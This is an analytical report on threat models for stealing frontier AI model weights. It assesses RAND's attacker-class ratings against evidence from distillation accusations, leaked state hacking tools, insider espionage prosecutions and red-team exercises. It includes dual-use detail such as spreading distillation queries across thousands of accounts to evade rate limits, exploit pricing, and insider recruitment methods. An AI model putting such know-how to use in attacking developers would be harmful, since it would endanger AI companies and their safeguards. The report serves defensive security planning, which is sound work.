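By 2026, American developers were complaining that Chinese competitors were copying their models. In September of that year, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Next Web reported the accusation in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

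Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). The defence has some merit. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body, describes distillation as a cost-effective way to transfer skills from large models to small ones and distinguishes authorised from adversarial uses. Distillation also isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, so a company using this standard technique can still be breaking its supplier's terms.

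The accusations are stronger evidence than a laboratory paper but weaker than a confirmed case, because the accusers have a commercial or political interest and outsiders can't easily check their evidence. Sources also disagree about how much the copying achieved. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Frontier Model Forum writes of "minimal performance loss", whereas Brown and colleagues say models distilled through customer access typically perform much worse than the originals. A company can distil its own model under ideal conditions, which may explain part of the difference.

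A new rating would have to specify the attacker's aim. If the aim is to copy some valuable skills, such as programming, the 2 for OC4 now looks too low. A 4 seems reasonable, especially against RAND's average victim, which has no special defences against such copying. Large AI companies have the staff and computers to do it, and the accusations suggest that they are willing. If the aim is a model that matches the original in everything, the public evidence doesn't justify raising the score. Large AI companies are also hard to classify as attackers, since they can spend far more than OC3's $1 million but don't necessarily have a state's spies or legal powers.

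RAND counted distillation as a way to steal weights, though whether it belongs on such a list is debatable. The argument for including it is that a developer or government cares about who gets a dangerous ability, and a good imitation without safeguards could be as harmful as a stolen original. Leaving distillation out could give a company with perfectly guarded servers a false sense of security.

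The argument against counting distillation as weight theft is that the developer's weights are never copied. The thief ends up with different weights, needs a model of its own to start from and has to pay for training. Distillation also requires different protections, because isolated storage and guards do nothing against a paying customer. RAND's third security level limits how many answers a user can get with one set of credentials, but a company with thousands of accounts could spread its questions among them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept extraction in their later list of attack vectors but did not include distillation.

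Distillation is best rated separately, as a way to copy a model's abilities. Otherwise, a company could report that weight theft had become much more likely when its weights were as safe as before, or spend money securing its weights when attackers were copying the model through its answers to customers.

### When to act on a laboratory result

Raters can err by treating every published attack as one that states already use. RAND says that researchers have published thousands of papers like one that used a phone's microphone to recover passwords from the sound of typing. If raters counted each paper as proof of state use, they would give OC5 a 5 for nearly every attack. Researchers choose problems that are new and interesting, and they can often keep the target in a fixed position in their lab. A spy agency has little reason to record typing if it can bribe an engineer.

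Evidence of attacks in the field can include unconfirmed reports. As an example of software that communicates across an air gap, RAND cites badBIOS, which a security researcher described in 2013. Nobody has independently confirmed that it existed. Other cases show that attackers can cross air gaps, so removing badBIOS wouldn't change the score. But the score for an attack method with fewer examples might depend on an unconfirmed report.

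It is also a mistake to dismiss an attack because it has only worked in a laboratory. Certificate authorities that kept using MD5 after 2004 could correctly say that nobody had used a collision to harm anyone, and Sotirov and colleagues found some still using it after years of warnings. Waiting until someone is harmed is especially risky with weights, because a developer can replace a forged certificate but can't get a stolen model back.

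How much evidence a company should demand depends on what the defence costs and how long it takes to build. Better hash functions were already widely available in 2008, so a credible theoretical attack was reason enough to switch. Rebuilding a data centre to block radio signals could take years and cost a great deal. Before starting, a company should want evidence that the attack works on hardware like its own, at a realistic distance, and that its likely attackers have no easier way in. But if the work takes three years, the company can't wait for a confirmed theft before it starts planning.

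## Leaked state hacking tools as evidence on the top classes

RAND's two strongest attacker classes, OC4 and OC5, account for 76 of the 190 feasibility scores, but most state operations in these classes stay secret. Leaks give outsiders a rare view from the attacker's side, including which tools an agency owned, what it paid for them and how it normally worked.

### Snowden's files and the NSA catalogue

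In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. Few people doubt that the files are real, because US prosecutors charged him with stealing government property. One of the files is a secret intelligence budget, which the Washington Post described in a report that the Daily Herald reprinted as *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*.

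According to the budget, American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. RAND cites this number to show how much the leading states do, but it doesn't measure theft. US officials call an operation "offensive" if it disrupts, alters or destroys data or machines. They call breaking in to collect information "exploitation", which would include stealing model weights.

Exploitation happened on a far larger scale. In 2011, a project called GENIE had implants (hidden software or hardware that gives an attacker control) in 68,975 machines. The agency expected that number to reach at least 85,000 by the end of 2013, on a yearly budget of $652 million. That is about $7,700 per implant, less than the $10,000 available to a lone professional in OC2. The average includes implants from earlier years, and some break-ins were surely very expensive, but the figure suggests that most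 of the agency's targets cost it little.

GENIE had 1,870 staff, but it fully used only 12 per cent of those machines in 2011 because people had to control them remotely. The NSA was introducing an automated system that could manage "potentially millions of implants". So in 2011, a shortage of labour protected many victims even after the NSA had got in. AI agents that can work through a network alone, as some did in the 2026 tests, would remove much of that protection.

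Many of the methods were ordinary. NSA engineers had templates for breaking into common brands of routers and firewalls. The agency also set aside $25.1 million in 2013 to buy software flaws from private sellers. RAND prices a zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million, so at those later prices the money would have bought between 10 and 2,510 of them. At $500,000 each, it would have bought 50, the number in RAND's example of an attacker with a large stock. RAND scores that method 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, and the budget makes the higher score plausible.

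Less often, CIA officers or soldiers placed hardware by hand. Another leaked NSA document, from 2010, describes staff opening shipments of network equipment, adding implants and sending the parcels on to the customers. The document strongly supports RAND's rating of 5 for OC5 on attacks through services and equipment, at least in terms of ability.

In December 2013, Der Spiegel published an NSA equipment catalogue of about 50 pages without saying who had supplied it. One item was a USB plug with a hidden radio, priced at just over $1 million for 50, or about $20,000 each. By 2024, anyone could buy a USB cable with similar abilities for $180, less than a hundredth of that price. The catalogue shows the minimum the NSA could do when it was written, but its prices are too old to show what amateurs can afford today.

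### EternalBlue and Vault 7

In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction the tools of the Equation Group, a hacking team that researchers believe is part of the NSA. The following April it released a large set of them, including EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The tools worked, and *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) identifies coding habits that link them to older Equation Group software. For example, whenever one of the exploits studied in the paper needed a name for a window, its developers used the letter "h", as they had since at least 2008.

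According to reports cited by RAND, the NSA had found the EternalBlue flaw years before the public learned of it. During those years, the NSA's use of it was an example of a state using a zero-day, which RAND scores 5 for both OC4 and OC5. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the leak. The WannaCry outbreak that May used EternalBlue to spread through computers that lacked the fix. RAND scores attacks on such machines in a different row of its table, where even amateurs get a 3. Analysts therefore have to check the date of an attack before counting it as evidence for a row.

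WikiLeaks published Vault 7, a collection of files about the CIA's hacking tools, in March 2017. In 2022, a jury convicted a former CIA programmer of leaking them, which leaves little doubt that they were genuine. RAND cites a newspaper report that the CIA had zero-days for phones, the main desktop operating systems, routers and web browsers. That range further supports the high scores for a large stock of zero-days. However, Apple said at the time that it had already fixed many of the iPhone flaws in the files. Flaws become less useful once they are fixed, so a list of everything an agency has collected can overstate what it can still use.

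### A Chinese copy of an American exploit

EpMe was an Equation Group tool that gave an attacker who already had limited access to a Windows machine full control of it. Microsoft fixed the underlying flaw in March 2017, after the American defence company Lockheed Martin reported an attack that used it. Microsoft attributed that attack to APT31, a hacking group linked to China, and nobody publicly connected it with the NSA.

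Four years later, Itkin and Cohen of the security company Check Point showed that APT31's tool was a copy of EpMe. The two programs laid out their data in the same way and shared several arbitrary values, including a pair of characters that meant nothing to readers of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The copy also contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA's developers had a reason to include that code, because they also used it in a sister tool that worked on Windows 2000. APT31's developers apparently kept it because they didn't fully understand what they had copied.

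A date stamp in the copy suggests that APT31 had made it by October 2014, well over two years before the Shadow Brokers released the original. RAND says the group acquired and used EpMe at least four years before its discovery, but four years seems to be the age of the NSA's original, which dates from 2013. The copy was nearly two and a half years old when Microsoft fixed the flaw.

It is unclear how APT31 got the NSA's Windows exploit, although *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014* (Schneier, 2021) summarises the case as a theft. Itkin and Cohen suggest that APT31 may have attacked the NSA's own infrastructure, captured the tool when the NSA used it against a Chinese target, or captured it on a third party's network that both sides were watching. Another Chinese group had probably rebuilt a different NSA exploit from captured network traffic.

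This case is evidence that Chinese hackers could recognise a good tool and adapt it, although before 2021 an analyst would reasonably have counted it as a zero-day they had found themselves. RAND's score for zero-days can stay the same, because it covers flaws that an attacker buys or captures as well as those it discovers. The case matters more for judging an attacker's willingness to use its best tools. Every use of a secret tool risks handing it to a rival, so a state has a reason to save its best ones for the targets it cares about most, which might well include the weights of a frontier model.

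### What contractors charge

In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of internal files from the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon on a public website. The files named targets in places including India, Thailand, Vietnam and South Korea. Two i-Soon employees confirmed the leak to the Associated Press. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight of the company's staff with hacking for Chinese state agencies.

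i-Soon's prices were low for state espionage. The New York Times reported that a local government in China paid less than $15,000 for access to a Vietnamese traffic police website. US prosecutors said i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. At those prices, an OC4 operation's maximum budget of $10 million would buy at least 133 inboxes. Many of i-Soon's jobs therefore look more like OC2 or OC3 operations, even though the customer was a state.

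These prices don't show how often i-Soon failed, since it charged for the inboxes it got into. They also don't justify lowering RAND's OC4 scores, which describe the most capable attacker in the class. But they suggest that a company shouldn't assume every state-backed attacker is that capable.

DeSombre Bernsen (2025) interviewed about 30 specialists, many of them colleagues, for *Crash (exploit) and burn* and found a similar contrast between the American and Chinese markets. American agencies pay high prices for accurate and stealthy zero-days, while China outsources operations on shorter contracts and keeps using flaws after they become public. If that is right, leaked NSA tools are still a fair guide to what a rich state could build, but a poor one to how a Chinese operation against an American AI developer would usually begin.

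### Second-hand exploits in 2025 and 2026

In the best-confirmed recent case, Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, admitted stealing eight components of hacking tools over three years. He sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million, according to a February 2026 Department of Justice press release, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. CyberScoop identifies the employer as Trenchant, a unit of L3Harris. According to Uren (2025), *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, the broker, Operation Zero, says it resells exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

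The sale price was at most $500,000 per component, while the contractor lost $35 million, or about $4.4 million per component. The loss isn't the same as the development cost, but the gap suggests that a buyer can get advanced tools for far less than they are worth to their owner. A gang with OC3's maximum budget of $1 million could buy two components at that price. Analysts can't assign the eight components to rows of RAND's table because the public record doesn't describe what they do.

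Much more is known about Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, although its origin is less certain. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three users in 2025:

- In February, a customer of a surveillance company used parts of it in highly targeted attacks.
- In the summer, suspected Russian spies hid the same exploits on compromised Ukrainian websites.
- By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using the whole kit on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

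Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands and doesn't name the original developer. The *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), by the security company iVerify, attributes the kit to the United States. TechCrunch's report, excerpted in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), says that L3Harris "likely" built it. Two former employees had told TechCrunch that Trenchant developed at least part of it. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) restates this as "definitely of US origin", which is a stronger claim than two anonymous sources can support. Trenchant's connection to both Williams and Coruna doesn't show that Williams sold Coruna.

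How quickly Coruna spread matters more for the ratings than who built it. It passed from a surveillance company's customer to ordinary criminals in less than a year, though an expert quoted by Schneier thought it had cost millions of dollars. Google Threat Intelligence Group later described another such kit, DarkSword, a set of exploits for newer iPhones that several unconnected attackers had used in four countries. One of those attackers was the Russian group that had used Coruna.

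By then, Coruna posed little threat to a company with up-to-date phones, because the kit works only on iPhone software up to version 17.2.1 and Apple had released version 17.3 in January 2024. Even a company at RAND's first security level, which installs updates within a month, would have been safe from it for about a year before Google first saw the kit. Coruna is therefore good evidence that gangs can use old state-grade exploits on devices that haven't been updated, but not that they can match a state against a phone with the latest software.

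### Flaws that China's companies must report

A large stock of zero-days is worse for defenders than a single zero-day, because an attacker with 50 can lose several and still get through each layer of protection. RAND's main evidence that states have such stocks is a Chinese rule on reporting software flaws.

A Chinese regulation in force since September 2021 requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours of learning about them. RAND instead describes it as a law requiring people to tell the state about a zero-day before they tell the company responsible for the product. The effect is similar, since developing a fix often takes much longer than two days. RAND also cites reports that the Chinese state uses this information in attacks.

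The rule gives China a steady supply of flaws, but most of them won't last long. Once a company knows about a flaw, it can release a fix, and the flaw then works only against people who haven't updated. A zero-day that an attacker finds and keeps secret can last much longer. RAND cites its own 2017 study, which found that the median time before an outsider detects one is five years. For a weight theft that takes a year or more, a few long-lasting flaws might be more useful than dozens that expire within weeks.

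It is also unclear who inside the Chinese state receives the reports. If only a few elite teams do, the rule supports RAND's score of 5 for OC5 but not its 4 for OC4. Other states can stockpile zero-days in other ways. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use, and governments can also buy zero-days from companies. DeSombre Bernsen notes that about half of the zero-days Google found attackers using in 2023 and 2024 came from companies that sell to governments.

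### Whether public cases understate what states can do

RAND argues that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate both how often advanced attacks happen and how feasible they are. The leaks strongly support the claim about frequency. Before 2013, nobody outside government could have known that one American project had implants in tens of thousands of machines. EpMe shows that another attack can go unnoticed even when one is detected, since investigators found a copy of the tool but not the original.

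The argument about feasibility is less certain, since secrecy hides failures as well as successes. Suppose that states attack 100 companies and succeed 70 times, which would be a 4 on RAND's scale. If 7 of the successes and 21 of the 30 failures become public, the visible success rate is 25 per cent, or a 2. If the same 7 successes and only one failure become public, the visible rate is 88 per cent, or a 5. The public record could therefore make states look weaker or stronger than they are. RAND is probably right about the quietest operations, because an attack that nobody notices has usually worked.

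The leaks offer only modest support for RAND's assumption that states have kinds of attack unknown to security experts. They revealed many previously unknown flaws and tools, but nearly all fit familiar categories, such as exploiting software or tampering with equipment. That may be partly because RAND drew on the same leaks when it compiled its list of categories. The leaks may also omit an agency's most sensitive methods, since presumably very few people have access to them.

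But analysts can also overestimate the top agencies. The leaked American budget listed Iran, North Korea, China and Russia as the "most challenging targets", so even the NSA found that some defenders made its work harder. The developers of Coruna, an extremely expensive hacking kit, programmed it to stop if an iPhone was in Lockdown Mode, a free setting that restricts some of the phone's features. They may have done this to avoid detection rather than because they knew the attack would fail, but the setting protected users either way.

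An analyst who treats every lack of known cases as a sign of stealth will never find a reason to lower a score. It makes more sense to allow for hidden abilities in areas where states have been ahead of the public before, most clearly zero-days but also codebreaking. There is much less reason to do so where the obstacle is physical, as when an attacker would have to copy a whole set of weights through a slow side channel.

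## Espionage and trade-secret cases as evidence on insiders

Court records can show who made the first approach, what the employee received, what the employee could access and how the employer found out. Leaked hacking tools reveal little about how an attacker recruits an employee. A rater needs these facts for three rows of RAND's table: bribery and extortion, which both score 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 for OC1 to OC5, and candidate placement, which scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5.

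Guilty pleas and verdicts are stronger evidence than indictments and lawsuits, which contain only allegations. Even a verdict may not stand, as the best-known AI case shows.

### Linwei Ding's two thousand pages

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The trade secrets concerned Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of them into a supercomputer, not model weights.

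Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China and told potential investors he could adapt Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before resigning.

That month, according to the original indictment, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files while in China, and then learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. It checked his earlier activity only after that, and found the main theft, which had begun about 19 months before. If that account is right, Google caught him more because of his outside business than because of the copying.

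Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). They later expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. They pointed to his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai. The defence said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*).

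A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence about the Chinese government but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge wrote that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

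Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding was appealing in October when the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the sanctions covered five Chinese entities.

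In February 2026, an analyst could reasonably have listed Ding as evidence of what a state can do. By September, the court's findings supported listing him only as an insider in OC3. The sanctions don't change that, because the State Department can impose them without proving its case to a jury.

The Ding case is also weak evidence for the bribery score. That row covers an outsider who pays or persuades an employee to help, and the start-up's interest in hiring Ding doesn't show that it asked for Google's files. If an employee decides alone to steal, the employee is the attacker, and the relevant scores are those for the access that employee can get, such as direct physical access to sensitive systems, where OC3 gets a 3.

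### Employees on their way out

Other recent cases at technology companies involve people who were changing jobs. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft after transferring more than 3,600 files from his employer. The stolen technology included systems for detecting missile launches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Prosecutors said he moved about half the files after accepting a job with a competitor. Gong's 46-month sentence was nearly four times as long as Ding's, so sentence length is a poor guide to how many files someone took.

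Two companies made similar allegations in 2025 lawsuits, which are not court findings. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, accused an engineer of copying confidential files around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. The chipmaker Intel accused a dismissed engineer of taking about 18,000 files in his last days there, after its security controls blocked an earlier attempt.

Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer, arrested in October 2026, of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Until a court decides the case, raters shouldn't count it as an insider attack or guess whether anyone recruited the engineer.

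Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added former employees to the list of attack vectors when they extended RAND's method to AI know-how. Their example is a 2025 indictment that matches Ding's, although Ding took the documents while he still worked at Google. RAND's list for weights reasonably leaves out former employees, because a former researcher can remember a training technique but not terabytes of numbers, so most of the danger ends when the company withdraws access.

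Ding finished the main copying about eight months before he resigned, so a company that watched employees closely only once they gave notice would have been too late to stop it.

### Employees whom someone recruited

Three older prosecutions show how outsiders win an employee's help.

| Case | Approach | Reward | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun and an engineer at GE Aviation, 2017–18 | An invitation to speak at a Chinese university | $3,500 and travel costs | The engineer cooperated with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested Xu |
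| Sinovel and an engineer at AMSC, 2011 | A job offer from his employer's biggest customer | A contract reportedly worth about $1.7 million | AMSC found its stolen software in a Chinese wind turbine |
| A Saudi official and Ahmad Abouammo of Twitter, 2014–15 | Contact through Abouammo's work | A luxury watch and at least $200,000 | A US jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 |

Xu was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who used a false name and posed as an ordinary academic contact. After the talk, he asked the engineer for technical details and then for a list of the files on a work laptop. By then GE was helping the FBI, which used the exchange to draw Xu to Belgium. A jury in Ohio convicted Xu in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to steal secrets, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years.

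The approach closely fits RAND's account of recruitment. RAND says that people overestimate how hard it is to recruit an employee because they imagine a spy asking the employee to betray the company, but the recruiter can pretend to be anyone and choose a story that suits the employee's goals. If the employee reports the contact, the report may point to someone who doesn't exist. Xu was captured, but the United States sent him back to China in 2024 in a prisoner exchange.

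The engineer in the Sinovel case, Dejan Karabasevic, headed a department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary and had access to the code that controlled its customers' turbines. An Austrian court convicted him in 2011, and an American jury convicted Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker, in 2018. US prosecutors said the theft cost AMSC more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs. The $1.7 million reward was small compared with that loss, and a thief who wanted a frontier model could likewise decide that paying an insider was worth the money.

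Prosecutors charged a second Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, who left for Saudi Arabia the day after the company confronted him and has never stood trial. They allege that he looked up private data on more than 6,000 accounts over six months in 2015, starting within a week of meeting a Saudi official. According to the charges, his work as an engineer didn't require access to that data. If so, Twitter could have prevented much of the harm by restricting his access, even without knowing that anyone had recruited him.

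### What the cases imply for bribery and extortion

These cases support the rating of 4 for bribery by OC4. Saudi Arabia recruited at least one employee of a large technology company, and allegedly two, and Xu got an engineer to travel to China and give a talk for a few thousand dollars. But Xu's operation failed, which a rater who counted the trip alone as a success would miss. Under RAND's definition, a paid talk counts as a success only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights.

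The best evidence for OC3 comes from ordinary crime. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support workers to copy customer data. The criminals apparently didn't need a state's help. However, support workers usually earn far less than AI researchers, and customer records are easier to copy than a model, so the case doesn't show that a gang could bribe an engineer who has access to weights.

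These cases give further reason to doubt OC2's score of 1. A lone professional could afford a payment the size of Xu's, and RAND itself describes a local criminal offering someone $1,000 for a favour. But a lone professional may lack a convincing cover story and has more to fear from arrest than a foreign state does.

Much depends on whether employees report the offers they refuse. Suppose that a recruiter approaches one employee after another, that 5 per cent accept, and that the first report ends the operation. The chance that someone accepts before anyone reports is:

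chance of success = a / (a + (1 − a) × r)

Here a is the share of employees who accept and r is the share of refusals that lead to a report. If 2 per cent of the employees who refuse report the offer, the recruiter succeeds 72 per cent of the time, which rates a 4. If 10 per cent report it, the recruiter succeeds 34 per cent of the time, which rates a 2. These figures are invented, and a real recruiter would choose targets carefully and eventually run out of them. But the figures suggest that a company can reduce the risk a lot by making it easy to report a strange offer, even if its staff become no more loyal.

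Xu's invitation might also belong in a different row. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list elicitation (drawing information out of someone through a seemingly innocent conversation) and seduction as separate vectors. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes neither, so its experts may have counted such approaches as bribery and cooperation, or as social engineering.

None of the cases above depended on threats. RAND's examples of extortion are accusations that Russia threatened the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers and reports that China coerces exiles, so they don't directly support OC3's score of 4. The experts' score may still be right, since RAND points out that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten violence, and a frightened employee has good reason to keep quiet. But by that argument, the scores of 1 for OC1 and OC2 look low.

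Bribery can also turn into extortion. RAND describes recruiters who persuade an employee to do something small and improper, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose it. A court record might describe the payment but omit the threat that kept the employee cooperating.

### Candidate placement and the North Korean workers

RAND's three examples of candidate placement, in which an attacker gets its own person hired, include Kim Philby and Marcus Klingberg. Philby fits because Soviet intelligence recruited him before he joined British intelligence. Klingberg, who passed Israeli research on biological and chemical weapons to the Soviet Union, fits less clearly, though he was a long-serving spy in a sensitive post.

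Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, is a poor example of an insider placed in a company to steal from it. She had worked there for about nine years when US customs officers found more than 1,000 company documents in her luggage in 2007. In 2012, a judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage. The theft conviction doesn't show that anyone arranged for Motorola to hire her.

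Far more recent evidence comes from North Korea, whose government earns money from thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs abroad under false identities. In July 2025 an Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers. She kept the companies' laptops at her home, which made the workers appear to be in the United States. The Justice Department said the scheme used 68 stolen identities, affected 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

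Most of these workers apparently wanted wages, but a job can also give them access to secrets. In a separate case announced in June 2025, prosecutors alleged that someone overseas had used the scheme to reach restricted technical data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

RAND rates operations by the resources they use, so the scheme doesn't fit its score of 3 for candidate placement by OC4 merely because North Korea is a state. Getting one worker hired took a stolen identity, a competent programmer and a private individual with room for laptops. A gang of ten professionals with $1 million could obtain all of these. The scheme doesn't need the years of training that make candidate placement demanding in RAND's description.

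The case for keeping OC3's score at 1 is that the North Koreans could apply to any company, while a weight thief needs a job at a particular one, in a role that could lead to access to the weights. Nobody has published how many applications the North Koreans made, and 309 companies may have hired them after thousands of others rejected them.

Suppose each application to the chosen company has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a useful job. A gang that submitted 12 candidates would have a 22 per cent chance of getting at least one hired, just enough for a rating of 2. But once the company spotted one false identity, it would probably check the others, so the real chance could be lower.

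Detection after hiring can also prevent harm when screening fails. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean worker after four video interviews and a background check. Its security team noticed malicious software on the new employee's computer and cut off the machine within about half an hour, before the worker reached anything of value.

A score of 1 for OC3 looks too low for RAND's average technology company if the company hires remote staff without meeting them. It is still reasonable for a developer that interviews candidates in person and gives new recruits no route to the weights. Under RAND's rule for choosing protections, raising the score to 2 would move defences against planted candidates from the fourth security level to the third. Checking that a remote employee is the person on the identity card takes little effort, so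 a company can do it before settling the exact score.

### How often insiders spy

Individual cases can't show which kinds of case are typical. The most useful source for that is a database of American spies kept by PERSEREC, a personnel-security research centre at the US Defense Department. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) analysed 173 people who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2007.

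Of the spies who began after 1990, two-thirds volunteered and 80 per cent received no payment. Divided loyalties became a more common motive. More than a third had no security clearance, so checks on cleared staff alone would have missed them.

These figures suggest that money is a less important motive than the word "bribery" implies. They also show why RAND's examples need to be sorted by motive and by who made the first approach. RAND lists the FBI agent Robert Hanssen under bribes and cooperation, but he approached Soviet intelligence himself, for what he said were purely financial reasons. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade, is a better example of recruitment, although her recruiters appealed to her political views rather than greed.

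The database can't be used to calculate how often recruiters succeed, because it has no record of the people who turned them down. Suppose investigators catch 10 spies who were recruited. If recruiters had approached 13 people, their success rate would be 77 per cent, a rating of 4. If they had approached 50, it would be 20 per cent, a rating of 1.

The chance that any one employee will spy is equally hard to calculate. The 173 cases amount to about three a year, in a country where roughly four million people hold security clearances. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees who work with weights would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of a spy each year. This estimate is almost certainly too low, because investigators don't catch every spy and a company that holds something unusually valuable will attract recruiters who ignore the average clearance holder.

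The opposite mistake is to estimate the rate from a company chosen because it had a case. Twitter had roughly 4,000 employees in 2015, and prosecutors charged two people over their conduct there. That is one in 2,000, hundreds of times the national rate. But this calculation uses Twitter only because someone recruited its staff, and thousands of companies of similar size have no such case.

How much espionage appears to come from insiders rather than hackers also depends on the source. The Center for Strategic and International Studies counted 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, and 46 per cent of them involved hacking. PERSEREC's database lists only people, so someone relying on it alone could conclude that hacking hardly matters.

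### Cases that courts never see

Court records include only thieves who were caught, and clumsy thieves are easier to catch. Ding spoke publicly about his new company while still on Google's payroll, and Jin had a one-way ticket to China. A skilled insider who copied one useful secret and stayed in the job might never appear in court. Some victims also keep quiet to protect their reputation, or because a trial could reveal more about the secret.

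Enforcement priorities affect the record too. From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative directed prosecutors to look for Chinese economic espionage. A rise in cases during those years could reflect more theft, more investigation or both. Prosecutors who concentrate on one country will also find fewer thieves working for other countries or for themselves.

Many of the China Initiative's cases had little to do with stolen secrets. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) identified 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Several prosecutions of academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in 2022. Both cases concerned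 what the researchers had told funding agencies about links to China, so neither should be counted as a theft.

*Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (Kim, 2018) examined a sample of Economic Espionage Act cases from before the initiative. About one in five defendants of Asian heritage were never proven guilty of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants. Counting arrests would therefore overstate the threat, especially from employees of Asian heritage. A company that relied on such a count might watch its Chinese-born engineers closely and overlook someone like Hanssen.

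None of these cases concerned a full set of frontier weights, so raters have to decide how much of the evidence applies to weight theft. The evidence on recruitment applies best, since an engineer with access to weights can receive a flattering invitation or a job offer just as an aviation engineer can. The evidence on removing the material is the least applicable, because a frontier model would not fit on the low-capacity memory stick that could hold Ding's 2,000 pages. A recruited engineer might be more useful for supplying a password, and the rest of the theft would then look to investigators like an ordinary break-in.

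## Red-team tests as a check on the ratings

In a red-team exercise, an organisation authorises testers to attack it as a real adversary would. The testers can record how many people they used, how long they took and which attempts failed. Court cases provide little evidence about failed attempts because they begin with a thief who got caught. Red-team exercises are the closest raters can get to an experiment, but testers publish few results, and most of those concern targets other than AI developers.

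### Placing a test in an attacker class

A vulnerability scan is a much smaller exercise, in which software checks a company's machines against a list of known flaws and common mistakes and reports what it finds. It can cover thousands of machines in a night, but it doesn't trick employees or combine several minor weaknesses into a way in. A red team starts with a goal, such as reading a particular file, and takes any route the rules allow. Usually only a few managers know about the exercise, so it also tests whether the security staff notice.

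A scan measures only one of the three chances that make up a RAND score, the chance that the weakness exists. Wiz, a cloud-security company, reported in 2025 that 65 per cent of 50 leading private AI companies had leaked working passwords or keys on GitHub, a site for sharing code. RAND gives amateurs a 3 for exposed passwords and keys, meaning a 40 to 60 per cent chance. Wiz's figure doesn't confirm RAND's, though the two are close, because Wiz measured whether keys could be found, not whether an attacker could use them to get closer to the weights. A leaked key to a minor test service, for example, wouldn't help.

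A rater needs to know a red team's people, time, money and starting position to place it in an attacker class, because these define the classes. The size of the team and the length of the test are better guides than the price, which can mislead. Three testers who each charge $2,000 a day for five weeks cost $150,000, which is an OC3 budget, but most of that is wages, which self-employed criminals don't pay themselves.

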